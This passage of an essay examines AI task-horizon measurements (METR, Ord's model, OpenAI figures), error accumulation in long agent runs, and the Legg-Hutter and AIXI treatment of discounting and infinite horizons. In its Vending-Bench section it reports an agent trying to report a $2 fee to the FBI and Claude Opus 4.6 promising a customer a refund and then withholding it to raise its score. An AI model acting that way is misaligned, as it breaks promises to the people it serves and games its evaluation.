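The reported values are all lower than predicted, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is less than a third of the prediction. Given how well these systems do at longer tasks, they fail at short ones more often than a constant failure rate would suggest.

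Chance could explain part of this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes, not far from 27. The three systems also attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't three independent tests.

The shape of METR's curve explains much less. METR's formula can come close to Ord's. If β is about 1.39, the two curves have the same slope at the 50% point, and METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of 0.37T, which would be 106 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's data must have moved the fitted curve far from the one Ord's model predicts, although the fitting mistake that METR later corrected may have contributed.

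A likelier cause is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a machine. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, its 50% horizon is one hour on one kind and 24 hours on the other, and Ord's model holds exactly for each kind. On the mixture, the agent's 50% horizon is about 3 h 25 min, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. The true figure is 41 minutes, because the harder kind lowers the success rate even on short tasks. On 24-hour tasks, the model predicts a success rate below 1%, but the agent succeeds 25% of the time because it still completes half of the easier kind.

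In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He also found that tasks hardly get harder for machines as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The 27-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is near the end of this flat part of the curve, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

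OpenAI's records provide a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for October 2026 of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so with a constant failure rate per hour, the success rate on them would be 46% squared, or 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts about 5% for the longer tasks. The agents beat the prediction in both months, perhaps because researchers hand over a long task only if it looks suitable. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

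These differences become much larger at task lengths that nobody has tested. A curve of METR's form that passes through both reported horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 gives it about a 21% chance of completing a 48-hour task, which is ten times its 50% horizon. Ord's model gives it a 0.1% chance. Even accurate measurements on tasks that last a few hours therefore can't settle how a system would perform over months.

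### Why lasting competence needs error correction

If an agent can't repair its mistakes, any constant error rate above zero will eventually make it fail. With a 1% chance of error per step, its chance of making no errors falls to 50% after 69 steps and to about 0.004% after 1,000. An agent that catches and fixes 90% of its errors can go about 690 steps before its chance of leaving none unfixed falls to 50%, and one that catches and fixes 99% can go about 6,900. In both cases, that chance still approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

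The result is different if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 10% chance per step of getting back. In the long run it will be on course about 91% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.11), even though it will eventually go off course. Over a long enough period, it will therefore fail a test that requires an unbroken record but score well on one that uses the long-run average.

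Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models can keep following a simple procedure. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so any failure was in carrying out the instructions.

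Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were perfect at the start. But their accuracy fell as the run went on, and Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made, and this was true of larger models too.

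The failure rate rose within a single long run, whereas in METR's and OpenAI's figures it appears to fall as tasks get longer. Both patterns can occur together because agents that complete long tasks tend to be working on the kinds of task that suit them. This makes failure look rarer at greater lengths, but an agent may still get worse during any one task as its mistakes accumulate.

Models trained to reason before they answer largely avoided the effect of earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many steps in one reply, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. But a running total is a strict test because an early mistake makes every later total wrong unless the model goes back and finds it, whereas a shopkeeper who miscounts the stock can count it again the next week.

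Vending-Bench, built by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, is closer to the shopkeeper's situation. An AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. It has a notepad and other storage tools because it can't keep the whole history in view. Each decision is easy, but a run can last up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock.

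Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task made $844. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In bad runs, the agent typically made a small error, such as assuming that an order had arrived before it had, and then failed to get back to normal business. In one run, Claude decided to close the business and then tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's working memory filled up.

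In November 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and scores the agent's bank balance at the end. It adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro earned $5,478 at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. Avoiding collapse is only part of doing well over a long period. Agents had become much better at staying in business for the year, but Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's result.

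Ending the simulation after a year also affects which behavior scores well. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, to save money. A real shop might lose that customer for years, but losses after the simulation's last day don't affect the score.

### Whether a thousand-year task horizon would amount to superintelligence

If the 50% horizon is now a working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a thousand years of full-time work after about 16 more doublings, in less than five years. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, the doubling times add up to 36 months, at which point the horizon would become infinite.

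Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve. A commenter replying to tdo read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 27 minutes. But Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours on METR's chart in early 2026, only a few months late. The curve was much further off for real work inside AI companies.

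People disagree about what a thousand-year horizon would mean. One view is that a system with one would be a superintelligence, because it could reliably finish a task that can't be split up and that would take a computer science graduate who never aged a thousand years to do alone. No human has ever done anything like that, so such a system would be far beyond any of us.

The reply is that the machine might get a thousand years too. METR's definition, like Ngo's, doesn't specify how much time the machine gets, so a system could have an infinite horizon and work at exactly the graduate's pace. It would be remarkably persistent, but no more intelligent than the graduate. On this view, an infinite horizon is less extraordinary than it sounds, because it means only that, given as much time as a person, the machine can do whatever the person could do with enough time.

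I think the reply is right about the definition, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses task horizons to forecast rapid progress. If the machine needs centuries to finish its longest tasks, those tasks can't contribute to the next doubling a few weeks later. In the forecast where each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon still has to double infinitely many times in the nanosecond or so that remains after about 370 doublings. No machine could carry out even a short task in that time, so its improvement at long tasks can't be driving the growth.

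Taken literally, an infinite 50% horizon means the chance of success stays at or above 50% however long the task is. An imperfect agent can achieve this, but only if its failure rate falls fast enough. If its chance of failing is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, its chance of never failing is exactly 50%. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the agent is certain to fail eventually, even though the risk still shrinks every year.

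A machine can also be superintelligent without being able to work indefinitely. Suppose a machine can solve, in one year and with 99% reliability, problems that would take ten thousand experts a decade, but it always breaks down in its twentieth year. It would easily pass the test that Genewein and colleagues propose, while the tireless graduate with a thousand years to work would be too slow to pass.

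## The universal definition of intelligence and the claim that every horizon is too short

A test that compares machines with people depends on how long people work and live. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to anything from a fly to a machine far beyond human ability, so they did not define it by comparison with people. Their *Legg-Hutter score* adds up an agent's performance over every task that a computer can describe, with no time limit. They rejected a limited horizon because every horizon is too short for some task.

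### Building the score

The score starts with one agent in one environment. The agent's *value* there is the total reward it can expect to collect over an unlimited future. For a policy π in an environment μ,

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second and so on, and E means the average over everything that might happen by chance. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, an agent can go up or down, and it receives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if it does the opposite of what it did in the previous cycle. An agent that always alternates collects everything there is, and an agent that always goes up collects nothing.

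Legg and Hutter then combine the values from different environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many computable environments. They measure the complexity of an environment by K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a random string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

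They chose these weights because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and predicts 58.

The Legg-Hutter score is the weighted sum over all the environments they admit:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. The score favours breadth over depth. If the shortest description of chess against a strong opponent took 1,000 bits, winning every game would add less than 10^(−301) to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter accept this. They rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep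 Blue can only play chess.

### AIXI and its one free choice

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it discards the hypotheses that the observation contradicts and adjusts the weights of the rest. It then works through every sequence of actions and responses that could follow, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

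Suppose an agent faces two doors and considers only two hypotheses: a 10-bit program in which the left door always gives a reward, and a 12-bit program in which the right door always does. The first has four times the weight of the second, so the agent gives it a probability of 80% and opens the left door. If it gets no reward, it switches to the right door for good. AIXI does the same with infinitely many hypotheses.

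AIXI's action in cycle k, according to Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, maximises the expected value of

r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m,

where m is the last cycle that counts. Hutter calls the choice of m the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He would have liked to set m to infinity, but found difficulties with that.

No computer can run AIXI or compute the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The score can still define what a judge should estimate, and the horizon matters for that purpose.

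### What the argument proves

Hutter (2006) argued against limited horizons in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, before he and Legg used the argument in their definition. He wrote that a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. It is easy to prove that every finite horizon is too short for some environment. For any number h, there is a computable environment that gives no reward until step h + 1. A judge who stops at step h will give every agent zero there, however well or badly it prepared for the reward.

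The proof shows that no single finite horizon is long enough for every task, but it doesn't show that any task needs an infinite one. For each horizon h, the proof uses a task for which h is too short but h + 1 is long enough. The argument therefore doesn't rule out using different finite horizons for different tasks or at different times.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines one such scheme, a variant of the Legg-Hutter score called pragmatic general intelligence. It measures an agent's success at each goal over the time-scale natural to that goal. Cooking a meal might get an hour and bringing up a child twenty years. Goals don't have to share a time limit, but somebody has to decide each goal's natural time-scale, and a goal such as keeping a river clean may not have one.

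A judge can also combine many horizons by scoring an agent's average reward over the first step, the first two steps, the first three and so on without end, and then taking a weighted average of these scores. Every finite horizon counts, so no task is too long to affect the result. For example, the test of length h could have a weight of 2/((h + 1)(h + 2)). The one-step test then has a third of the weight, the two-step test has a sixth, and all the tests longer than 98 steps share 2%.

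This is equivalent to discounting. A reward at step k counts in every test of length k or more, so later rewards count in fewer tests. With the weights just given, the reward at step k has a total weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). More generally, any discount that never increases and has a finite sum is equivalent to a weighted average of cut-offs, so the choice between a cut-off and a discount is less fundamental than it looks.

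The argument also depends on the definition being universal. Legg and Hutter want to cover every computable task, so there is no longest one. A definition of superintelligence could instead cover only the tasks that people care about. The longest of these might be designing a store for nuclear waste that has to stay sealed for 100,000 years, and a horizon of that length would be enough for all of them. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. Losing those theorems would weaken the theory, but it wouldn't make the restricted definition wrong.

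### Hutter's list of horizons

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) reviewed the options for AIXI's horizon, and in a 2006 paper he calculated how far ahead several of them reach. He measured this by the number of further steps that hold half of the remaining discount weight. With a constant discount factor of γ = 0.95, that is about 14 steps, less than the 20 given by 1/(1−γ).

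| Option | Weight of the reward at step k | Steps that hold half the remaining weight | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | about 450 if m = 1,000 |
| Constant factor γ | γ^k | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | about 14 if γ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic discount | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 |
| Power-law discount | k^(−1−ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about 300 if ε = 0.5 |
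| Near-harmonic discount | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about 10,000 |
| Universal discount | 2^(−K(k)) | grows faster than any computable function | not computable |
| Infinite limit | 1 at every step | no limit | no limit |

A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the judge knows when the agent will stop. Hutter objects that people usually don't know this in advance, because how long they keep a system running depends on how well it works. A constant discount factor γ suits an agent that has the same chance of surviving each step. It is also convenient for proofs, but it introduces a time-scale, 1/(1−γ), that someone has to justify. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results about a universal agent from constant factors only to discounts that decay faster, which keeps the effective horizon below a fixed bound at every age.

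The quadratic and power-law discounts avoid a fixed time-scale because the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing and remarks that people of age k rarely plan for more than the next k years. These discounts also give the far future non-negligible weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives formulas for the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. At step 100, the formulas put 99% of the remaining weight within the next 90 steps for γ = 0.95 and within about the next 9,900 for a discount of 1/k².

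A growing horizon also makes sense because an agent can predict further ahead as it gains experience. In his 2000 paper, Hutter notes that AIXI's predictions are provably reliable only when its experience is much longer than the period it tries to predict. An agent with a hundred steps of experience has little basis for a plan that covers a million steps.

The growth has to come from fixed weights on particular steps, not from a window that moves with the agent. Hutter shows why with an agent that can claim a single prize whenever it likes. The prize is worth 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, 3/4 at step 4 and so on. If the agent considers only the current step and the next, waiting one more step always gets it a larger prize, so it keeps waiting and never claims one. Fixed weights give the agent no reason to change its plan, because the relative importance of any two steps is the same whenever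 it considers them.

Hutter prefers the universal discount, which gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. This discount has the longest horizon possible if the total must be finite and possible to approximate from below. For most k the weight is no more than 1/k, but numbers with short descriptions get far more weight than their neighbours. For example, a short program can print 2^(2^16), which has 19,729 digits, but no short program can print a typical 1,000-digit number. A reward at step 2^(2^16) therefore counts for far more than a reward at a typical 1,000-digit step, even though it arrives much later.

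### The two agents under each option

We can now use these options to compare the steady agent, which earns 0.9 per cycle, with the exploring agent, which earns 0.2 per cycle while it explores for 80 cycles and 1.0 per cycle from then on. If w is the share of the weight that falls after cycle 80, the exploring agent's weighted average is 0.2(1 − w) + w, or 0.2 + 0.8w. Whatever the discount, this is more than the steady agent's 0.9 exactly when w is more than 7/8.

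This gives the crossing points already found, m = 640 for a fixed lifetime and γ ≈ 0.9983 for a constant discount factor. With the quadratic discount, only 1/81 of the weight falls after cycle 80. The exploring agent gets 0.21, and the steady agent scores much higher.

This is true even for a discount whose horizon grows without limit, because a judge who applies it from the first cycle is judging an agent with no past, and at that age the horizon is very short. The horizon grows later, when the exploring agent has already lost reward by exploring.

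An agent that chose its actions by the quadratic discount, and knew how much reward exploring would lose and gain, would behave differently from both. If it starts exploring at cycle s, its gain compared with never exploring is 0.8/(s + 80) − 0.7/s, which is negative until s = 560 and largest at about s = 1,160. The agent would therefore earn 0.9 per cycle for more than a thousand cycles before spending 80 cycles exploring. With a constant discount factor, the choice is the same at every age, so the agent would explore immediately or never.

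Of these schemes, only the fixed lifetime and the constant factor are open to the objection that every horizon is too short. The others still differ on when a present sacrifice is worth making, so avoiding the objection doesn't settle how much the future should count.

### When the limit is infinite

The last option on the list has no discount. For a problem with finitely many actions, Hutter finds the best action for each lifetime m and then picks an action that is best for infinitely many values of m. Such an action always exists, so the rule is well defined, but it can produce terrible behaviour.

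His example is an agent that earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for a day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then take 100 off. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days and then take 10,000 off. The longer its lifetime, the longer it should work first, so an agent that follows the infinite limit works every day forever and gets no reward, which is the worst possible result. By repeatedly working for two days and resting for four, it could have been on holiday two-thirds of the time.

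An agent that knew the rule perfectly would do the same, so AIXI's ignorance isn't the cause of the trouble. Hutter suspected that the infinite limit works properly in environments where events far apart in time don't depend on one another too strongly, but he had no proof. He was also unsure how much the horizon matters. It might be a central problem for any system that plans, or it might hardly matter as long as m is very large and has a short description, such as 2^(2^16). A criterion with that m still has a bounded horizon, even though 2^(2^16) nanoseconds is longer than the age of the universe by a factor with more than 19,000 digits.

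### Capping the total reward

Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a different one for each γ. They observed that discounting keeps the total reward finite and determines how much a delay matters. They limited the total reward in any environment to at most 1, which keeps the total finite without discounting, so they could drop the discount from the formula and add up the rewards.

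A preference about time remains, because every environment that obeys the rule has some schedule for giving rewards. In the up-and-down example, the possible reward halves with each cycle, as it would under a constant factor of 1/2. Another environment might give no reward for a million cycles and then all of it at once. Legg and Hutter themselves say that the rewards already include this preference.

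The steady agent's environment breaks the rule in its second cycle, since 0.9 + 0.9 is more than 1. Admitting it requires shrinking the rewards so that no agent could collect more than 1 in total. There are many ways to do this, and four of them give the following values if both agents behave as before.

| Factor applied to the reward in cycle k | Steady agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 for the first 1,000 cycles, then 0 | 0.900 | 0.936 |
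| 0.001 × 0.999^(k−1) | 0.900 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 × 0.95^(k−1) | 0.900 | 0.213 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 0.900 | 0.210 |

Each row describes a different environment, and all four count towards the Legg-Hutter score, with weights that depend on the length of each environment's shortest program. The judge no longer picks γ, but the ranking still depends on how much weight goes to environments that give rewards early and how much to those that give them late. The judge affects those weights by choosing the programming language in which to measure K, since a reward schedule that takes a few bits in one language may take many more in another.

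Some critics told Legg and Hutter that real environments don't keep rewards within a limit, since nothing makes the rewards stop. They replied that reward is an interpretation of what happens, so limiting reward limits the goal, not the universe. This is a fair answer, but they added that one simple way to impose the limit is to apply geometric or harmonic discounting, which puts the discount back inside the environment.

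In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, wrote that in a task without an end, the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, and someone has to choose a discounting scheme. They also list a time horizon or discounting scheme among the core assumptions behind AIXI. The 2007 definition is consistent with this, because its restriction to some environments is itself such a choice. But without a unique solution, the definition can't show that one way of weighing the future is the correct one. Anyone who says that a superintelligence must be optimal in the long run has to say which long-run criterion they mean.

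### How close a finite test can come

The cap on total reward in Legg and Hutter's formula also implies that, for any one agent, a long enough finite test can approximate the agent's full score to any desired precision. Legg and Hutter don't draw this conclusion themselves.

Suppose the judge will accept an error of 0.01. The weights of all the environments have a finite sum, so the judge can make a finite list of environments that leaves out less than 0.005 of the total weight. An agent can't earn more than 1 in any environment, so the omitted environments contribute less than 0.005 to its score. The agent's expected total in each listed environment is also finite, so after enough steps, the reward it can still expect to collect there is less than 0.005. The judge finds this number of steps for each listed environment and takes the largest. A test of that length on the listed environments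 gives a result at most 0.01 below the true score. The result can't be above the true score, because rewards are never negative.

The same reasoning applies to rankings. If one agent's score is higher than another's by 0.02, a test with an error below 0.02 for both agents will rank them correctly. Every longer test on the same environments, or on a larger list that contains them, will give the same ranking. So whenever two agents differ in their Legg-Hutter score, some bounded-horizon criterion ranks them correctly. A horizon can always be too short for some task, but as the horizon grows, the tasks it is too short for carry less and less weight in the agent's score.

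This weakens the case for an infinite horizon, but less than it might seem, because the proof shows that a long enough test exists without giving a way to find its length. The test can also be extremely long. If two agents differ only at chess, their scores might differ by less than 10^(−301), and a test would have to be that accurate to tell them apart.

More importantly, the necessary test length depends on the agent. Suppose an environment has a button that pays 1 the first time the agent presses it, no matter when, and nothing after that. This environment obeys the cap on total reward. An agent that waits a million steps before pressing the button has a value of 1 there, but it scores zero on a test of 999,999 steps. A slightly longer test would score this agent correctly, but not one that waits a billion steps. No fixed length is enough for every agent, because for any length there is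 an agent that first presses the button after the test ends.

Lengthening the test doesn't reduce the worst-case error across agents. If the shortest description of the button environment takes 20 bits, every finite test will underrate some agent by at least 2^(−20), about one part in a million.

If a judge considers only agents whose programs are below a certain size, one test length is enough for all of them, because there are finitely many. But a short program can compute an enormous number and wait that many steps. As the size limit rises, the necessary test length grows faster than any computable function, and no general procedure can work it out.

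A bounded test therefore works well for agents the judge already has, but no single length fixed in advance is adequate for every agent that anyone might build. Whether this counts against the test or the Legg-Hutter score depends on what one thinks of the agent that waits. In the button environment, the score gives it the same value as an agent that presses immediately, though it scores lower in some other environments, such as one where the prize halves with every step of delay. But the agents that no finite test can detect are exactly those that put off an easy success for longer than anyone is willing to watch, and few people would want a definition of superintelligence to give them credit for it.

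## How to compare agents when there is no last step

Because Legg and Hutter cap total reward, a judge never has to compare infinite totals. Without the cap, an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle and one that earns 1.0 both have an infinite total, although the second does better every time. A judge who wants to count the whole future without a cap needs another way to rank endless streams of reward. Mathematicians have several methods for this, which don't always give the same ranking.

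### Three long-run criteria

The *limiting average* is the value that the average reward over the first T steps, (r₁ + … + r_T)/T, approaches as T grows. An agent that earns 0 for a million steps and 1 on every step after that has a limiting average of 1, because the bad start makes up a smaller and smaller share of its history. It ties with an agent that earns 1 from the beginning.

One agent *overtakes* another if, from some step onwards, its running total is always larger, which means that it wins every test that is long enough. The agent that earns 1 from the beginning gets a million ahead and stays there, so it overtakes the slow starter. Overtaking therefore compares agents over an unlimited future using only the results of bounded tests.

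*Blackwell optimality*, which the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1962, uses discounting without picking a single discount factor γ. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ between some threshold and 1. The slow starter loses here too, because its discounted total is only γ^1,000,000 times its rival's.

If two agents have different limiting averages, all three criteria rank the one with the higher average first. The exploring agent, for example, beats the steady agent on all three. The criteria can rank two agents differently only if the agents' averages are equal or don't exist.

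*An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) discusses a pair of reward streams, halved here to fit a scale from 0 to 1. The first agent earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The second earns c once, then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Both have a limiting average of 1/2. The first agent leads by 1 − c after an odd number of steps and trails by c after an even number, so if c is between 0 and 1, the lead keeps changing and neither agent stays ahead. The first agent's discounted total minus the second's is 1/(1+γ) − c, which approaches 1/2 − c as γ approaches 1. Under Blackwell's criterion, the first agent is therefore better if c is at most 1/2, and the second is better if c is larger.

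| First agent | Second agent | Average | Overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 0 for a million steps, then 1 | tie | first | first |
| 0.9 forever | 0.2 for 80 steps, then 1 | second | second | second |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.4, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tie | no verdict | first |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.6, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | tie | no verdict | second |

Jonsson considers the average not selective enough, because it would still produce a tie if the single payment were a million. He considers overtaking too selective, because there may be no best policy under it. *Average overtaking* is a compromise that averages the running lead. In his example, the lead alternates between 1 − c and −c, so it averages 1/2 − c. The result matches Blackwell's except at exactly c = 1/2, where average overtaking gives a tie.

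The limiting average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives the example of one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

No explicit rule can rank every pair of streams in a way that most people would find fair. Jonsson cites a proof of this for streams made up only of 0s and 1s, where a fair ranking has to meet two conditions. Raising a reward without lowering any other must improve a stream, and swapping two rewards must make no difference. Any explicit rule must therefore leave some agents unranked, ignore some improvements or treat some steps as more important than others. A cut-off ignores improvements after the last step that counts, and discounting treats earlier steps as more important.

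The same choice arises when an agent either achieves a goal or doesn't. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) compares strategies by their chance of having reached the goal by step t. A strategy with the highest chance of ever succeeding overtakes every strategy with a lower chance. If two strategies are equally likely to succeed eventually, overtaking can still favour the faster one. For example, if one agent has a 50% chance of finishing each day and another has a 1% chance, both will almost surely finish, but the first is more likely to have finished by any given date.

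However, overtaking accounts for speed only in such ties. Suppose one agent has a 99% chance of finishing tomorrow and otherwise never finishes, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing each day. The second overtakes the first, but only after about 12,600 years.

### A prize that grows while the agent waits

Hutter's game with a single growing prize shows how each way of weighing the future affects an agent's behaviour. An agent that collects the prize in cycle k receives a reward of 1 − 1/k, and the game ends.

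With a fixed deadline m, waiting costs nothing until the deadline, so the agent collects in cycle m. With a constant discount factor, waiting from cycle k to the next raises the prize from (k − 1)/k to k/(k + 1) but multiplies its value by γ. The wait is worthwhile when

γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k,

which is the same as k < 1/√(1−γ). For γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is about 4.5, so the agent still waits in cycle 4 and collects in cycle 5.

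| How the agent weighs the future | Collects in cycle | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline at cycle 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.95 | 5 | 0.80 |
| γ = 0.999 | 32 | 0.97 |
| Fixed weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) | 2 | 0.50 |
| This cycle and the next, equally | never | 0 |
| Every future cycle, equally | no best choice | – |

In the last row, no policy is best because the agent could always get more by waiting one cycle longer, yet an agent that waits forever gets nothing. A judge could settle for a nearly best policy, since collecting in cycle 1,000 already comes within 0.001 of the limit. The three long-run criteria don't help choose a policy. Every policy has a limiting average of 0, including never collecting. Under the overtaking criterion, collecting one cycle later is always better. Under discounting, the best cycle to collect in gets later without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is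 best for every γ close to 1.

Hutter summed up the danger as "Immortal agents are lazy". In his other example, the agent keeps working for a holiday it never takes. That happens because the agent finds the best action for each finite lifetime and then takes the limit as lifetimes grow. Comparing whole policies by their limiting average gives a much better result. Suppose the agent works one day and rests one, works two and rests four, works three and rests nine, and so on. After n rounds it has rested for (2n + 1)/(2n + 4) of the time, which is 87.5% after ten rounds and 98.5% after a hundred. Its limiting average is 1, the highest possible. The prize game has no similar solution because it awards its prize only once.

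### Agents that change their plans

The agent that counts only rewards from this cycle and the next always plans to collect in the next cycle, then changes its plan when that cycle arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a discounting scheme time-consistent if it never, in any environment, makes an agent change its plan just because time has passed.

They prove that a scheme is time-consistent exactly when the weights an agent uses at any later age are its original weights for the remaining steps, all multiplied by the same number. When an agent chooses between one reward at step 10 and another at step 11, only the ratio of the two weights matters. If that ratio changes as the agent gets older, its preference between some pair of rewards will reverse.

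A fixed deadline is time-consistent, since every step up to the deadline always has the same weight. A constant discount factor is also time-consistent, since the ratio between the weights of neighbouring steps is always γ. The quadratic weights in the table are too, because each weight depends on the step itself rather than on how far away it is. A moving window is not time-consistent, since a step just outside it has no weight today and full weight tomorrow. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that if the weights depend only on the delay, a constant discount factor is the only time-consistent scheme.

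*Hyperbolic discounting*, which economists often use to describe how people behave, also fails the test. It weights a reward n days away by 1/(1 + κn), where κ measures impatience. With κ = 0.2, $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and the $110, still a day away, is worth only $91.67, so the person takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people do switch like this.

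The same pattern can cause much more harm. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) models a smoker who can either endure the discomfort of quitting or die painfully. At every moment the smoker's best plan is to quit later, so the smoker never quits.

Small inconsistencies do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, using the sum of the changes in the weights from each age to the next. Rounding errors in γ therefore hardly matter, and neither does cutting off a discounted plan at a large enough depth. Game-playing programs commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter suppose that this rarely causes serious trouble because most games don't reward endless delay.

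Even a tiny window can be harmless if the agent discounts within it. Suppose an agent in the prize game considers only this cycle and the next, and discounts by γ = 0.95 per cycle. In cycle 4, it compares 0.75 now with 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and waits. In cycle 5, it compares 0.80 now with 0.95 × 0.833 = 0.79 and collects, just like the agent that considers the whole future. The agent that never collects has the same window but doesn't discount within it.

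An agent that knows it will change its mind can also plan for this by treating its future selves as other players in a game. For example, when the agent with the undiscounted two-cycle window reaches cycle 2, it might expect to collect in any odd cycle and wait in any even one. It then waits in cycle 2 because it expects a larger prize in cycle 3. In cycle 3 it collects, because it expects to wait in cycle 4 and would otherwise get nothing within its window. It gets 2/3 and never has a reason to depart from this plan.

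The opposite arrangement, collecting in even cycles, is equally stable but yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one stable arrangement exists in every environment their assumptions allow. There can be more than one, which they see as another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the start.

### Whether a short horizon is irrational

AI researchers have debated short horizons while discussing "convergent rationality", the idea that sufficiently capable systems tend to become ideal goal-directed agents. One side held that an agent that cares only about the next hundred-millionth of a second could still be rational and competent, even if its preferences look strange to us. People have limited goals too, such as eating ice cream within the next half hour or being the youngest person to achieve something. The other side objected that agents with finite horizons can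 have time-inconsistent preferences, which many people would call irrational.

The two sides turned out to have different agents in mind. Two seconds after the start, an agent that began by caring about the next five seconds may care about either the three that are left or a new five-second period, which ends seven seconds after the start. The defender of short horizons accepted that the agent with the moving period seemed less rational.

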